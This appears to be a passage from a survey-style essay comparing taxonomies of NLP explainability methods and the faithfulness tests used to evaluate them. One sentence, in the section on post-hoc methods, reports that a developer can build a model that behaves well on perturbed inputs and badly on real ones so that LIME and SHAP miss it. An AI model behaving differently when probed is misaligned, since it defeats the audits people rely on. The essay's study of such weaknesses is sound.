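The order of the rows reflects a trade-off. A heat map can only mark particular words in the input, while a written explanation can use ideas that appear nowhere in it. Madsen and colleagues argue that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less. They consider this trade-off unavoidable because an explanation that people can use must leave things out. The right balance depends on the application and the audience.

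A version of CAGE trained without access to the answer produced nearly the same explanations as the version with access. The generator may therefore not have used the prediction it was supposed to explain, a weakness Jacovi and Goldberg saw in generators trained on human explanations.

Other rows fit the pattern less well. An adversarial example is easy to check, because one only has to confirm that the prediction changed and the meaning did not. It should also be easy to understand, since people find explanations by contrast helpful, although Madsen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this. At the abstract end of the table, test sets that target a particular linguistic weakness record what the model does, and Madsen and colleagues see little reason to doubt their faithfulness. How abstract an explanation is may matter less than whether it depends on the model at all.

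Madsen and colleagues also concede that a global explanation isn't always more abstract than a local one. The table places global forms above local ones, but printing all of a model's weights would give a global explanation at the lowest possible level of abstraction. Their comparison is also limited because the sample explanations are invented and often show each method at its best. The survey includes no quantitative comparison because no unified benchmark existed.

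### The case for post-hoc methods

Madsen and colleagues chose post-hoc methods partly for accountability. If a deployed model causes harm, a court may need an explanation that nobody planned for when the model was built. Banks already audit models after building them, and post-hoc methods fit that routine. Self-explaining designs tend to be specific to one task, and companies rarely build them. People can also apply a post-hoc method to a self-explaining model, and agreement between the two explanations would support both.

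Post-hoc explanations are guaranteed not to reduce a model's performance, but Representer Point Selection, one of the methods in the table, is a borderline case. It explains a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples, which is valid only if the network's last layer was trained with a penalty on large weights. If it wasn't, the method fits a new last layer that imitates the old one. The reported effect on predictions is minimal, but the explanation then concerns a slightly different model.

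Kernel SHAP has a similar problem because it deletes or masks words, and not every trained model can handle incomplete sentences. Madsen and colleagues therefore place it between post-hoc and self-explaining methods. They also report that a malicious developer can build a model that behaves well on altered inputs and badly on real ones, in which case LIME and SHAP explanations would not reveal the bad behavior.

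They acknowledge the criticism that post-hoc methods often give false explanations, and that a model not designed to be explainable may not be explainable at all. They respond that post-hoc methods are adaptable enough to be worth validating. By 2024 they were calling for a new paradigm.

### Sorting by what the explanation is about

*On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models* (El Zini and Awad, 2022) also classifies methods by timing, but adds two criteria: which part of the system a method explains and which models it works on. The parts are the word embeddings that enter the network, the inner workings that process them, and the decisions that come out.

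This arrangement makes room for work that the earlier IBM survey by Danilevsky and colleagues mostly left out. El Zini and Awad add more than 50 papers on embeddings and inner workings. Many of the embedding papers try to give meaning to single dimensions. An ordinary embedding has several hundred dimensions, and most words have a small value on nearly all of them, so no dimension stands for anything in particular. Sparse embeddings set most values to zero. To test whether a dimension of a sparse embedding has a recognisable meaning, researchers show judges its four highest-ranked words and one intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. Judges picked out the intruder with a precision of 92% for one sparse method and 42% for another.

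Separating embeddings from decisions is useful because an embedding can be readable in this sense even if a classifier doesn't use the readable dimensions. But the category for decisions contains LIME's scores, if-then rules, selected rationales and generated sentences, which look very different to a user. Madsen and colleagues separate most of these by using forms of explanation as rows.

The two surveys also disagree about whether a method by Park and colleagues is post-hoc. The method rotates trained word embeddings so that each word and each dimension has only a few large values. Madsen and colleagues treat it as a post-hoc explanation. El Zini and Awad describe the rotation as a post-processing step but label the method "inherently" interpretable in their summary table, perhaps because one can read the rotated embeddings directly.

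### Why post-hoc does not mean model-agnostic

*Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) divides post-hoc explanations into model-specific and model-agnostic ones. A method applied after training can still rely on a component that only some networks have, which makes it model-specific. The terms "post-hoc" and "model-agnostic" are easy to confuse because some methods, such as LIME, are both.

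El Zini and Awad classify all the methods they discuss for transformers, the networks built around attention, as post-hoc and model-specific. For example, tools that display attention weights in the language model BERT explain a trained network but would not work on one without attention. Another model-specific method they discuss adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to the gates of a particular kind of recurrent network.

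They also find self-explaining methods that are model-agnostic. They include a rationale-selecting design by Lei and colleagues, presumably because it does not require a particular kind of network to select the words or predict the label. They list a design by Liu and colleagues, which generates explanations while classifying, as model-specific, although they describe it as working "in a model-agnostic manner".

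The difficulty is partly that authors also use these terms to describe access to the model. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), for instance, calls any explanation that uses a model's internal structure model-specific, which would include gradient scores. Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving gradients and embeddings their own columns and using "model specific" only for methods tied to one architecture.

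### Access through an interface

The columns describe the access a method needs, but many users cannot choose how much access they have. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful generative models run on their providers' computers and accept only queries. Most users therefore cannot get these models' gradients, embeddings or internal states, whatever the architecture.

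Even methods in the black-box column can require more access than a model's interface provides. LIME and Kernel SHAP both work on numerical outputs, such as the 0.91 for the comedy sentence, but an interface to a language model may return only the word "positive". *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports that many interfaces provide at best the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, and that the interfaces to the Claude and GPT-5 families provide no log-probabilities to ordinary users.

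Authors disagree about how to classify access to output probabilities. Madsen and colleagues treat it as black-box, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* calls it "gray box", and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, counts it as white-box. Users therefore cannot tell from the claim that a method "needs only black-box access" whether it will work through a given interface.

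Fine-tuning complicates the order further, because some providers let customers train a closed model on their own data without seeing its weights. *Daunce* (2025) counts this as black-box access and uses it to trace the behaviour of OpenAI models to training examples. In the table of Madsen and colleagues, every method for finding influential examples needs gradients or deeper access. Fine-tuning access can therefore partly replace access to a model's internals, though the evidence for OpenAI's models consists of case studies, and the quantitative tests used a small image dataset.

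A provider can also offer more than its usual interface. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of access for outside evaluators. It places log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data at the grey-box level, and full access to gradients and internal states at the white-box level. A provider can offer some of these tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. It may hesitate to share log-probabilities because outsiders can use them to work out details of the architecture, such as the size of the model's internal representations. Model access therefore depends on an agreement between the provider and the evaluator as well as on the explanation method.

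When users can only query a model through its provider, cost becomes a constraint. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculate that one LIME explanation typically takes about 1,000 queries, so explaining GPT-4o's predictions for 50 examples would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100. They propose computing the explanation on a cheaper model and using it for the expensive one, provided that both give the same answer and the cheaper model has passed a statistical test on the task. On film-review sentences from the dataset behind the comedy example, this reduced the cost of LIME explanations for GPT-4o by a factor of 8.7 on average. Across their experiments, they report over 90% fidelity relative to explanations computed from the expensive model.

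Chlenski and colleagues give reasons for caution about such substitutes. They compared eleven models by their log-odds, which one can compute from two log-probabilities:

log-odds = log *p*(positive) − log *p*(negative)

For the comedy sentence, with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, the log-odds are about 2.3. If removing "best" lowered the first probability to 0.70, the log-odds would fall to about 0.8, so "best" would score about 1.5. In the experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the researchers removed one sentence at a time. Between open and closed models, the median r² (the share of variation in one model's values explained by the other's) was 0.67 for the predictions but only 0.40 for the scores. Models that agreed on an answer often relied on different sentences. Attention weights, which require deeper access, were similar across the open models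 but barely predicted these scores.

Liu and colleagues tested how well a borrowed explanation predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered inputs, using only inputs on which both models agreed, whereas Chlenski and colleagues compared the scores themselves. A substitute may therefore be adequate for predicting a closed model's outputs and still misidentify the sentences that model relied on. The statistical test also requires queries to the expensive model, because it compares explanations from both models on up to 50 inputs. In the worst case, it takes as many queries as explaining those 50 inputs directly, so the method saves queries mainly on larger sets.

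## Sorting by mechanism and judging by faithfulness

An explanation's scope, timing, form and access requirements do not show whether it accurately describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg addressed this question in an opinion piece that proposes no taxonomy or new method. Most of the NLP papers they reviewed did not name the quality they were testing in explanations, even when the test clearly concerned only plausibility or only faithfulness.

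The two qualities need separate tests because an implausible explanation can have two causes. Suppose a heat map for the comedy sentence highlights "the" and "and", a case similar to one discussed in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022). The classifier may rely on such words because of an accidental pattern in its training data, or it may rely on "best" and the map may be wrong. Readers would probably rate the map poorly either way, so their ratings cannot distinguish a strange model from a false explanation.

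### Guidelines for testing

Among the five guidelines Jacovi and Goldberg offer is that researchers should state whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness. Researchers also should not ask people to judge the quality of an explanation, because people cannot know whether it is faithful. If they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to score a method against.

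Researchers should also keep gold labels, the correct answers supplied by human annotators, out of faithfulness evaluations. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a favourable review as negative because it contains "unpredictable". A faithful explanation would highlight that word, but a test that rewards evidence for the correct label would penalise the explanation. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses the related practice of scoring a language model's written reasoning only when the model's answer is correct. It proves that under certain conditions this selection can reverse the faithfulness ranking of two models, though its experiments did not test the reversal.

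The other two guidelines are to give supposedly inherently interpretable models the same tests as post-hoc methods, and not to treat users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. Attention shows why such tests are needed, since many researchers considered it inherently interpretable before experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Nobody can directly compare an explanation with a network's "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests instead rely on three assumptions about how reasoning relates to inputs and outputs. They made these assumptions explicit but left debate about their validity to later work.

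The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If two classifiers agree on every possible review, this assumption implies that they reason identically, so a faithful method must explain them identically. Attention fails this test if its weights highlight "best" for one classifier and "comedy" for the other in the same review. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a practical version of the test by Ding and Koehn, who compare a model's word-importance scores with those of a distilled version trained to imitate it.

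The model assumption also provides a test for explanations that can make predictions. Suppose the rule "if the sentence contains 'best' and does not contain 'not', then positive" is offered as an explanation of the neural classifier. The rule labels "hardly the best comedy of the year" positive. If the classifier labels it negative, the rule doesn't reflect the classifier's reasoning on that sentence. Researchers measure the rule's fidelity by counting such disagreements over many sentences. A heat map cannot make predictions, but researchers can ask people to guess the model's output from the input and the map.

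These two tests depend on different halves of the assumption. The test of the rule assumes only that the same reasoning leads to the same predictions, which is hard to dispute. The comparison of two models assumes the converse, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, and Lyu and colleagues reject this. Different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list from any input but use different steps, so it would be wrong to explain them identically. Lyu and colleagues add that the assumption treats the model as a black box, although people want explanations because models should not be black boxes.

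Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, construct pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. They edit one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The copies would disagree on other questions, so they do not refute the assumption as stated. But real tests compare models on a limited set of inputs, where these two could look equivalent.

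The prediction assumption applies a similar idea to a single model. It holds that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. A faithful method should then give similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Suppose that changing "the year's best" to "this year's best" in the comedy sentence moves the probability from 0.91 to 0.90. LIME fails if its highest score moves from "best" to "comedy". One such pair disproves faithfulness by this standard, but proving faithfulness might require checking the entire input space.

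Text makes this test hard to apply because the smallest possible change is usually a whole word or character. The assumption is also doubtful for nearly identical inputs. Lyu and colleagues imagine two cat pictures that differ only in fur length. A network might recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears, with similar confidence. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. With only two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its label half the time. An explanation that changes between similar inputs may therefore be faithful, because the model's reasoning may have changed too.

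The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. If this is true, a heat map can be faithful, and researchers can test it by erasure, deleting words and running the model again. Suppose the map gives "best" the highest score and "the" the lowest. If deleting "best" lowers the probability of the model's original prediction from 0.91 to 0.55, and deleting "the" lowers it only to 0.90, the results support the map.

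The independence assumption fails when one word can substitute for another. Lyu and colleagues give the example "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", from Wallace, Gardner and Singh. Suppose the probability of a negative label is 0.95, and deleting either "mediocre" or "bad" lowers it only to 0.93 because the other word remains. If the two words contributed independently, deleting both would lower it to 0.91, but it might fall to 0.50. A map that gave both words high scores would fail a test that deletes one word at a time, even though the classifier depends on at least one of them being present. Jacovi and Goldberg knew that researchers had criticised this assumption and did not necessarily endorse it.

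### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers mostly used these tests to find counterexamples and conclude that a method was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because they expected every method to fail. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and some different reasoning processes must have the same explanation. For example, a method that marks one of the eight tokens in the comedy sentence has only eight possible results, so if the classifier could reach 0.91 in nine different ways, at least two of them would have the same token marked.

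Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for ways to tell when a method is faithful enough to be useful. One possibility is to grade faithfulness by model and task, since a method might work for film reviews but not for question answering. Another is to grade it by region of the input space, down to single inputs. A user could then rely on the explanation of one decision even if the method fails elsewhere. They did not provide these measures but challenged the field to develop them.

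Zaman and Srivastava's experiments offer some support for grading. They checked how often faithfulness measures for free-text explanations give the higher score to the explanation that fits the edited model. Continuous measures did this better than yes-or-no ones, but all the measures often failed to beat a random baseline. Grading does not remove the underlying assumptions either. In the "mediocre, maybe even bad" example, a graded erasure test would give a good map a low score instead of failing it outright.

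### Five properties and five families

The final version of Lyu and colleagues' survey, published in 2024, covers more than 110 methods. It aims partly to make the classification by Danilevsky and colleagues more complete and intuitive. It focuses on methods that explain why a model makes a prediction, since a model may encode knowledge that it doesn't use.

Lyu and colleagues compare methods by the familiar axes of time, model accessibility and scope, and also by unit and form. The unit is what the explanation is expressed in, such as input features, training examples, concepts or interactions between features. The form is how the explanation is presented, for example as importance scores, a visualisation or natural language. They also discuss the target audience, but leave it out of the comparison because it depends on the task and the method.

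Surveys keep properties such as unit and scope separate because older taxonomies often mixed them. Some listed example-based, local and global explanations as three classes, although "example-based" describes the unit of explanation and "local" and "global" describe its scope. An influence function explains one prediction through training examples, so it is both example-based and local.

The term "saliency method" causes similar confusion. Strictly speaking, it describes an explanation's unit and form, which are features and importance scores. But some authors use it for a mechanism, calculating those scores by working backwards through the network. Bastings and Filippova, who argued for saliency methods over attention, also included methods that delete or replace words. A claim that saliency methods are faithful could therefore be about gradients alone or about LIME as well.

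Lyu and colleagues instead group methods into five families, mainly by mechanism, and describe each family by the five properties:

| Family | Time | Access | Scope | Unit | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based methods | Post-hoc | White-box | Local | Examples, concepts | Importance scores |
| Analysis of internal structures | Post-hoc | White-box | Local or global | Features, interactions | Visualisations, importance scores |
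| Backpropagation-based methods | Post-hoc | White-box | Local | Features, interactions | Visualisations, importance scores |
| Counterfactual intervention | Post-hoc | Black-box or white-box | Local or global | Features, examples, concepts | Importance scores |
| Self-explanatory models | Built-in | White-box | Local or global | Features, examples, concepts | Importance scores, natural language, causal graphs |

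Importance scores appear in every row, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that every family contains methods one could call saliency methods. This conclusion is slightly too strong by their own definition, because the similarity-based methods in the comparison score examples and concepts instead of features.

Similarity-based methods search the training data for examples or concepts whose internal representations are close to that of the new input. Methods that analyze internal structures examine components such as attention weights or single neurons. For example, one neuron in a language model that reads text character by character is active inside quotation marks. Backpropagation-based methods, such as gradient scores and layer-wise relevance propagation, start from the output and pass importance back to the input words.

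Counterfactual intervention changes a model's input or internal values and measures the effect on the prediction. LIME and SHAP change the input, while Vig and colleagues changed internal values in their study of gender bias. Self-explanatory models supply an explanation along with the prediction, either through a transparent architecture or by generating the explanation as an additional output.

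Grouping by mechanism separates some methods that look alike to a user. Nearest neighbours and influence functions both return training examples, and Sun and colleagues call both training-focused. But Lyu and colleagues place influence functions under counterfactual intervention because these functions estimate what would happen if a training example were absent, whereas a nearest-neighbour search only measures similarity.

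The distinction matters for faithfulness because the two methods can fail for different reasons. Nearest neighbours explain a prediction only if the model reasons similarly about examples with similar representations. The calculation behind influence functions assumes that the model's error is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of its parameters. The calculation can still work reasonably well when the error is not convex, but its accuracy in deep networks varies with their depth, width and training.

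### Six kinds of evaluation

Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues distinguish six kinds of evaluation and observe that authors typically use only one.

Axiomatic evaluation checks whether a method meets conditions that any faithful method should supposedly satisfy. For example, randomising a model's weights changes its predictions, so it should also change the explanations. Another condition, completeness, requires the importance scores to add up to a total for the output. A method that fails a sound condition is unfaithful, but one that passes may still be unfaithful. Some conditions are disputed, including the requirement that models with identical outputs receive identical explanations.

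In predictive power evaluation, researchers use the explanation to predict the model's decisions on unseen examples. Some explanations, such as lists of rules, can make these predictions directly. For others, researchers may train a second model that takes the explanation as input, but a model that is too capable can learn the task itself and do well even with a poor explanation. Lyu and colleagues are more doubtful about using people as predictors, because a wrong guess may only mean that the explanation was hard to understand, and people may struggle to set aside their own view of the correct label.

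Robustness evaluation applies the prediction assumption by checking whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly. Lyu and colleagues do not recommend it as a test of faithfulness, because instability may come from the model. They still see some value in it, since stable explanations are easier for people to understand.

Perturbation-based evaluation, which includes erasure, has the same problem when words interact. Deleting words can also produce ungrammatical text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. Researchers can retrain the model on the shortened texts, but then they are testing a different model.

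Ju and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Deleting one word and recording the change in the prediction is itself an explanation method, called leave-one-out. A test that uses this change as its standard measures how closely another method agrees with leave-one-out, so it favors methods similar to the test. Ju and colleagues could make any of three methods score best by changing how the test altered the words.

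White-box evaluation here means comparing an explanation with a known answer, not having access to the model. Researchers can apply the explanation method to a transparent model, such as a logistic regression, whose weights show which features matter. They can also alter a dataset so that only one clue is useful. With film reviews, for example, they might reassign the labels at random to break their link with the text, then change every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in the others. Any model that beats chance on this data must use the articles, so a faithful explanation should highlight them. However, a method that succeeds in such a simple setting may not do so on ordinary text.

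Human perception evaluation compares explanations with the words that people consider important. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, unless models reason as people do. Ju and colleagues trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about documents and then replaced the questions with empty text. The network kept its original answer for 64.0% of the samples. An explanation that gave the question little importance might therefore be faithful to this network even if it looked absurd to a person.

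Lyu and colleagues changed their recommendations between the 2022 preprint and the final version. The preprint recommended axiomatic, perturbation-based and white-box evaluation, as well as predictive power evaluation that uses models as predictors. The final version omits perturbation-based evaluation and cites the objection by Ju and colleagues. Both versions advise researchers to combine several kinds of evaluation and to state the assumptions behind them.

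Perturbation remains common in practice. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a framework for comparing post-hoc methods, uses perturbation-based measures, but replaces some that delete words completely with softer versions that earlier work found more accurate.

Even measures that are all called faithfulness measures can disagree. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different measures rank explanation methods for models that process documents. Several faithfulness measures produced similar rankings, but two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with them. For free-text explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two faithfulness measures gave opposite results for about 48% of cases in one question-answering dataset, averaged over four models.

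It is also hard to tell which measure is right. One test is whether a measure scores a reasonable explanation higher than a random one. But Lyu and colleagues note that if researchers already knew which explanations were more faithful, they would not need the measure. Zaman and Srivastava's edited models partly avoid this circularity, because the edits determine in advance which explanation should fit.

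### Why the families have no ranking

Lyu and colleagues consider it impractical and unfair to name the most faithful family, because each family contains very different methods. Guided Backpropagation, for example, can produce readable heat maps even for a network with random weights, so its maps may have little to do with how a network makes its predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation belongs to the same family but outperformed simple gradients in tests that deleted words.

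They advise users to choose methods that have both a theoretical connection to faithfulness and empirical support. This advice is hard to apply because the evidence is uneven. Researchers have rarely tested similarity-based methods for faithfulness. They have tested backpropagation-based methods more often, but mainly with perturbation-based evaluation, which the final survey no longer recommends. Counterfactual methods have the most evidence from recommended tests, mainly tests of predictive power and tests with known answers. The best-supported counterfactual methods are therefore a reasonable first choice, but their results are weak evidence for untested methods in the same family.

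### What timing still adds

Four of the five families are post-hoc, so timing only separates self-explanatory models from the rest. Knowing that a method is post-hoc doesn't show whether it searches for similar examples, reads attention weights, computes gradients or alters the input. Lyu and colleagues define self-explanatory models by timing and the other four families by mechanism, so their classification keeps some of the mixing of criteria that they criticise in older ones.

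Several methods do not fit the post-hoc label given to their family. Lyu and colleagues define a post-hoc explanation as one that comes after the prediction, but attention weights exist before it, and Danilevsky and colleagues had classified attention as self-explaining. The similarity-based family is also labelled post-hoc, but it includes the nearest-neighbour classifier of Wallace and colleagues, in which the neighbours determine the prediction. It also includes a model by Rajagopal and colleagues that Lyu and colleagues themselves call self-explanatory.

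Self-explanatory models present the opposite problem, because the label "built-in" covers two designs and only one guarantees that the prediction depends on the explanation. Some models predict first and then use a separate component to write an explanation. Lyu and colleagues liken these to post-hoc methods because the prediction does not depend on the explanation. Other models write the explanation first and give only that text to the component that predicts. The prediction then has to depend on the explanation in some way, although the component may use it differently from how a reader would.

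The timing of an explanation method matters to people who cannot retrain a model, and also to developers who want predictions to depend on explanations, because they usually have to arrange this before or during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs. They object that post-hoc methods explain a model whose training never connected the explanation to the computation.

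The language model Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts just before its output, and the score for each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions from that layer. Part of the prediction still depends on information without concept labels. The sum shows how much each component contributed, but not whether a component labelled "humour" really represents humour. Checking that would require a separate test, as it would for a concept that researchers identified after training.

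## The case for dropping the post-hoc versus self-explaining distinction

Most surveys kept the distinction between post-hoc and self-explaining methods, though they defined it differently. Søgaard (2022), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the distinction is faulty. In this short workshop paper, he examines ten taxonomies from 2018 to 2021, including those of Guidotti and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada, and Danilevsky and colleagues, and finds problems in all of them. In his own taxonomy, he keeps the local–global axis but replaces the post-hoc versus self-explaining axis with one based on how a method computes its result.

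### Faults in ten taxonomies

Søgaard looked for redundancy, gaps and inconsistency in other classifications. A 2019 survey by Carvalho and colleagues is redundant because it classifies methods as intrinsic or post-hoc, and then by whether they work inside the model or after it, which amounts to the same distinction. A 2020 grouping by Atanasova and colleagues into gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based methods has gaps, since a display of attention weights fits none of the three. Kotonya and Toni's 2020 classification is inconsistent because it defines one class by the part of the model used (attention) and others by the form of the explanation (rules or summaries), so rules derived from attention weights belong to two classes.

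Some of his criticisms are weaker. He argues that every model-agnostic method must be post-hoc, because a self-explaining model needs training that suits its architecture. But El Zini and Awad classify a rationale-selecting design as both self-explaining and model-agnostic.

Søgaard also misdescribes the survey by Danilevsky and colleagues. He says they classify most attribution methods, which score input features, as global and "ad-hoc", his term for their post-hoc category. But in their table, 27 of the 29 papers that used feature importance were local, and 22 were self-explaining. Only two were global and post-hoc. He is right that the survey covers few global methods, as Danilevsky and colleagues acknowledge.

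Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies classified four of them differently: LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, influence functions and TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a network's predictions. This is a small sample, and not all the differences concern when the explanation is produced. The classifications of LIME differed only on scope, with one taxonomy listing it as both local and global.

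Speith found similar disagreements about mechanism. One taxonomy classifies DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, while another does the reverse. He found that authors agreed more about which axes matter when they used scope, timing and generality. Inconsistent classification is therefore a problem for taxonomies in general, not a specific reason to drop timing.

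### After a prediction or after training

Søgaard's main argument is that a grid that classifies methods by both scope and timing uses "post-hoc" in two senses. For a local method, it means after inference, the step in which a model makes a prediction. LIME, for example, explains the comedy sentence after the classifier has output 0.91. A probe for parts of speech does not explain any particular prediction, and is post-hoc because the researcher fits it after the model is trained.

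The definitions in the IBM survey support the case for dropping the distinction. Danilevsky and colleagues define local post-hoc methods by operations performed after a prediction, but they define global post-hoc methods only by "additional operations", without specifying when these occur. Adding their 11 local and 3 global post-hoc papers together therefore combines two different properties.

Using "post-hoc" only for methods that explain a model after training would resolve this ambiguity. Speith uses the term this way when he contrasts training an explainable model with explaining a model after training. Under this definition, LIME and the probe are post-hoc in the same sense.

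The remedy does not answer Søgaard's other objection, that an explanatory component can join at any point during training. Suppose the comedy classifier trains for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. The method is post-hoc if a researcher fits a probe after the tenth epoch, and joint if the probe and the classifier train together from the start. Søgaard asks about a probe that trains with the classifier only during the last epoch. The probe could also start in epoch nine or eight, and no epoch is an obvious boundary between the two categories.

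His real example is TracIn, which estimates the influence of training examples from several checkpoints, copies of the model that developers save during training. Developers can run the calculation after training, but it needs information that the finished model no longer contains.

The probe is easier to classify by its effect on the model. Its errors may affect the classifier's weights during one epoch. Whether or not they do, the classifier does not use the probe to reach 0.91, so editing the probe afterwards would not change that prediction. By the causal test of Gao and colleagues, the probe is not intrinsic. The example is therefore a serious problem for definitions based on training time, but not for definitions based on the path of computation.

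### Søgaard's replacement

Søgaard describes an explanation method as a function of a model and a sample of texts, built from three kinds of operation. Forward functions run the model, possibly on altered texts, and record the output of its layers. Backward functions send gradients or relevance scores from the output towards the input. Inductive functions fit new parameters by minimising an error over the sample. To approximate a model *w* by a linear function *v*, for example, an inductive function minimises

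ℓ(*v*(*x*), *w*(*x*))

over the texts *x* in the sample, where ℓ measures the difference between the two outputs.

A method is global if and only if it includes at least one inductive function, and otherwise it is local. It is backward if it includes a backward function, and otherwise it is forward. Søgaard fills the resulting cells with methods such as these:

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
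| Local | Attention weights, LIME, influence functions | Gradient scores, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |
| Global | Probes, clustering of internal states, distillation into another model | Gradient-based weight pruning, dynamic sparse training |

The global backward methods use training signals to change or extend a model's parameters. Gradient-based pruning, for example, uses gradients to select which connections to remove.

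If surveys drop the distinction between post-hoc and self-explaining methods, attention and LIME fall into the same category, even though a classifier computes its attention weights while making its prediction and LIME requires running the classifier many more times. A rationale that a model selects during its forward pass would presumably fall into that category too. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the classification which of these methods work on an existing classifier and which require a new one.

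Søgaard wants a taxonomy to support conclusions about whole classes of methods, and he derives several. Methods in different cells of the taxonomy can't be equivalent, so researchers looking for mathematical equivalences only need to compare methods within a cell. Any local method can also describe a model globally if its results are aggregated over a representative sample. Local backward methods always produce attributions to the input, so only forward methods can compare a model's layers on a single input. He presents these last two conclusions as empirical observations, not formal results.

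The conclusion about equivalence covers only the explanation a user sees, and the procedures behind it can still differ. For a linear model, gradients and an unpenalised linear surrogate can yield the same weights, even though gradients require a backward pass through the model and the surrogate is fitted using only forward passes.

Influence functions are a counterexample to the claim about local backward methods. They use error gradients, which require a backward pass, so they should count as backward under Søgaard's definition. But they return training examples instead of scores for input words. The claim about layers is also doubtful. Danilevsky and colleagues note that gradients can be computed for any layer and that layer-wise relevance propagation can score features in intermediate layers. Søgaard excludes such results on the grounds that backward quantities are not interpretable before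 they reach the input, which is a judgement about their usefulness.

### Can a local method be unfaithful?

The boldest of Søgaard's conclusions is that only global methods can be unfaithful. He calls a method faithful if its fitted components have zero error. When a method approximates a model *w* by another model *w*′, its expected error is

ε = E[ℓ(*w*(*x*), *w*′(*x*))]

If ε is the rate of disagreement between the two models, a surrogate that matches the comedy classifier on 95% of a sample of reviews has an estimated ε of 0.05. This estimate holds only for reviews from the same distribution as the sample. Søgaard concludes that a global method can at best be faithful to within ε.

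He argues that local methods "read off" quantities that exist in the model, such as a gradient or an attention weight. Because these methods don't fit anything, he reasons, they have nothing to approximate badly. He adds in a footnote that people can still misinterpret these quantities.

LIME does not fit this account. Training its linear surrogate counts as an inductive function by Søgaard's definition, and the surrogate can make errors. For example, it might predict 0.80 for the comedy sentence without "best" when the classifier outputs 0.55. If LIME is local, as his table lists it, then a local method can be unfaithful even in his sense. His claim holds if LIME is global because it fits parameters, but then his table is wrong. He could keep LIME local by requiring global methods to fit their parameters on representative data, but a local method would then still have a fitting error.

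For gradients and attention the claim is true, but only under his definition of faithfulness. For Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and a correctly calculated number can fail to do that when it is presented as an explanation. For example, a classifier may be so certain that "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad" is negative that a tiny change to either "mediocre" or "bad" hardly moves the probability. Both gradients would be near zero. The calculation would be exact, but a user who concluded from the heat map that neither word mattered would be wrong.

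Attention weights can mislead in a similar way. In older attention-based models, the weights apply to the intermediate states of a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence and can carry information from one position to another. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that such weights correctly describe the importance of each state, but not necessarily the importance of the word at that position. If the state at "comedy" gets a weight of 0.6, much of the information in that state may have come from "best".

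Søgaard's claim therefore makes faithfulness a problem of interpreting the numbers. This is somewhat useful because the two kinds of error need different remedies. A closer fit can improve a surrogate, whereas a misunderstood gradient requires a better account of what gradients measure. But people use heat maps because they take them to show why the model made its prediction, and calling every exact gradient faithful would leave the question they most need answered unaddressed.

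### Three paradigms beyond the two

In their 2024 paper, Madsen and colleagues keep the two categories as descriptions of existing research but argue that neither approach has been fruitful. Madsen and two of the co-authors had earlier defended post-hoc methods in the survey where the comedy example first appeared. Supporters of the intrinsic paradigm, the 2024 paper's name for research on self-explaining models, believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained. Supporters of the post-hoc paradigm believe that a black box can be explained, though it may be very hard. According to Madsen and colleagues, both sides have taken faithfulness for granted.

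One argument against the intrinsic paradigm is that designers usually make only part of a model interpretable. A neural module network, for example, answers a question by building a readable program such as "find the items, filter them, return the largest number". But each step is a neural network, with little guarantee that it performs the operation it is named for.

Madsen and colleagues argue against the post-hoc paradigm on the grounds that researchers keep proposing methods that others later discredit. For instance, probes seemed to show that trained networks learn grammar, until experiments found equally strong results with untrained networks or randomised data. Madsen and colleagues concede that this history does not prove a faithful post-hoc method is impossible, but they object that nobody would know when one had been found.

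They propose three new paradigms, all of which train an otherwise ordinary neural network so that it can be explained.

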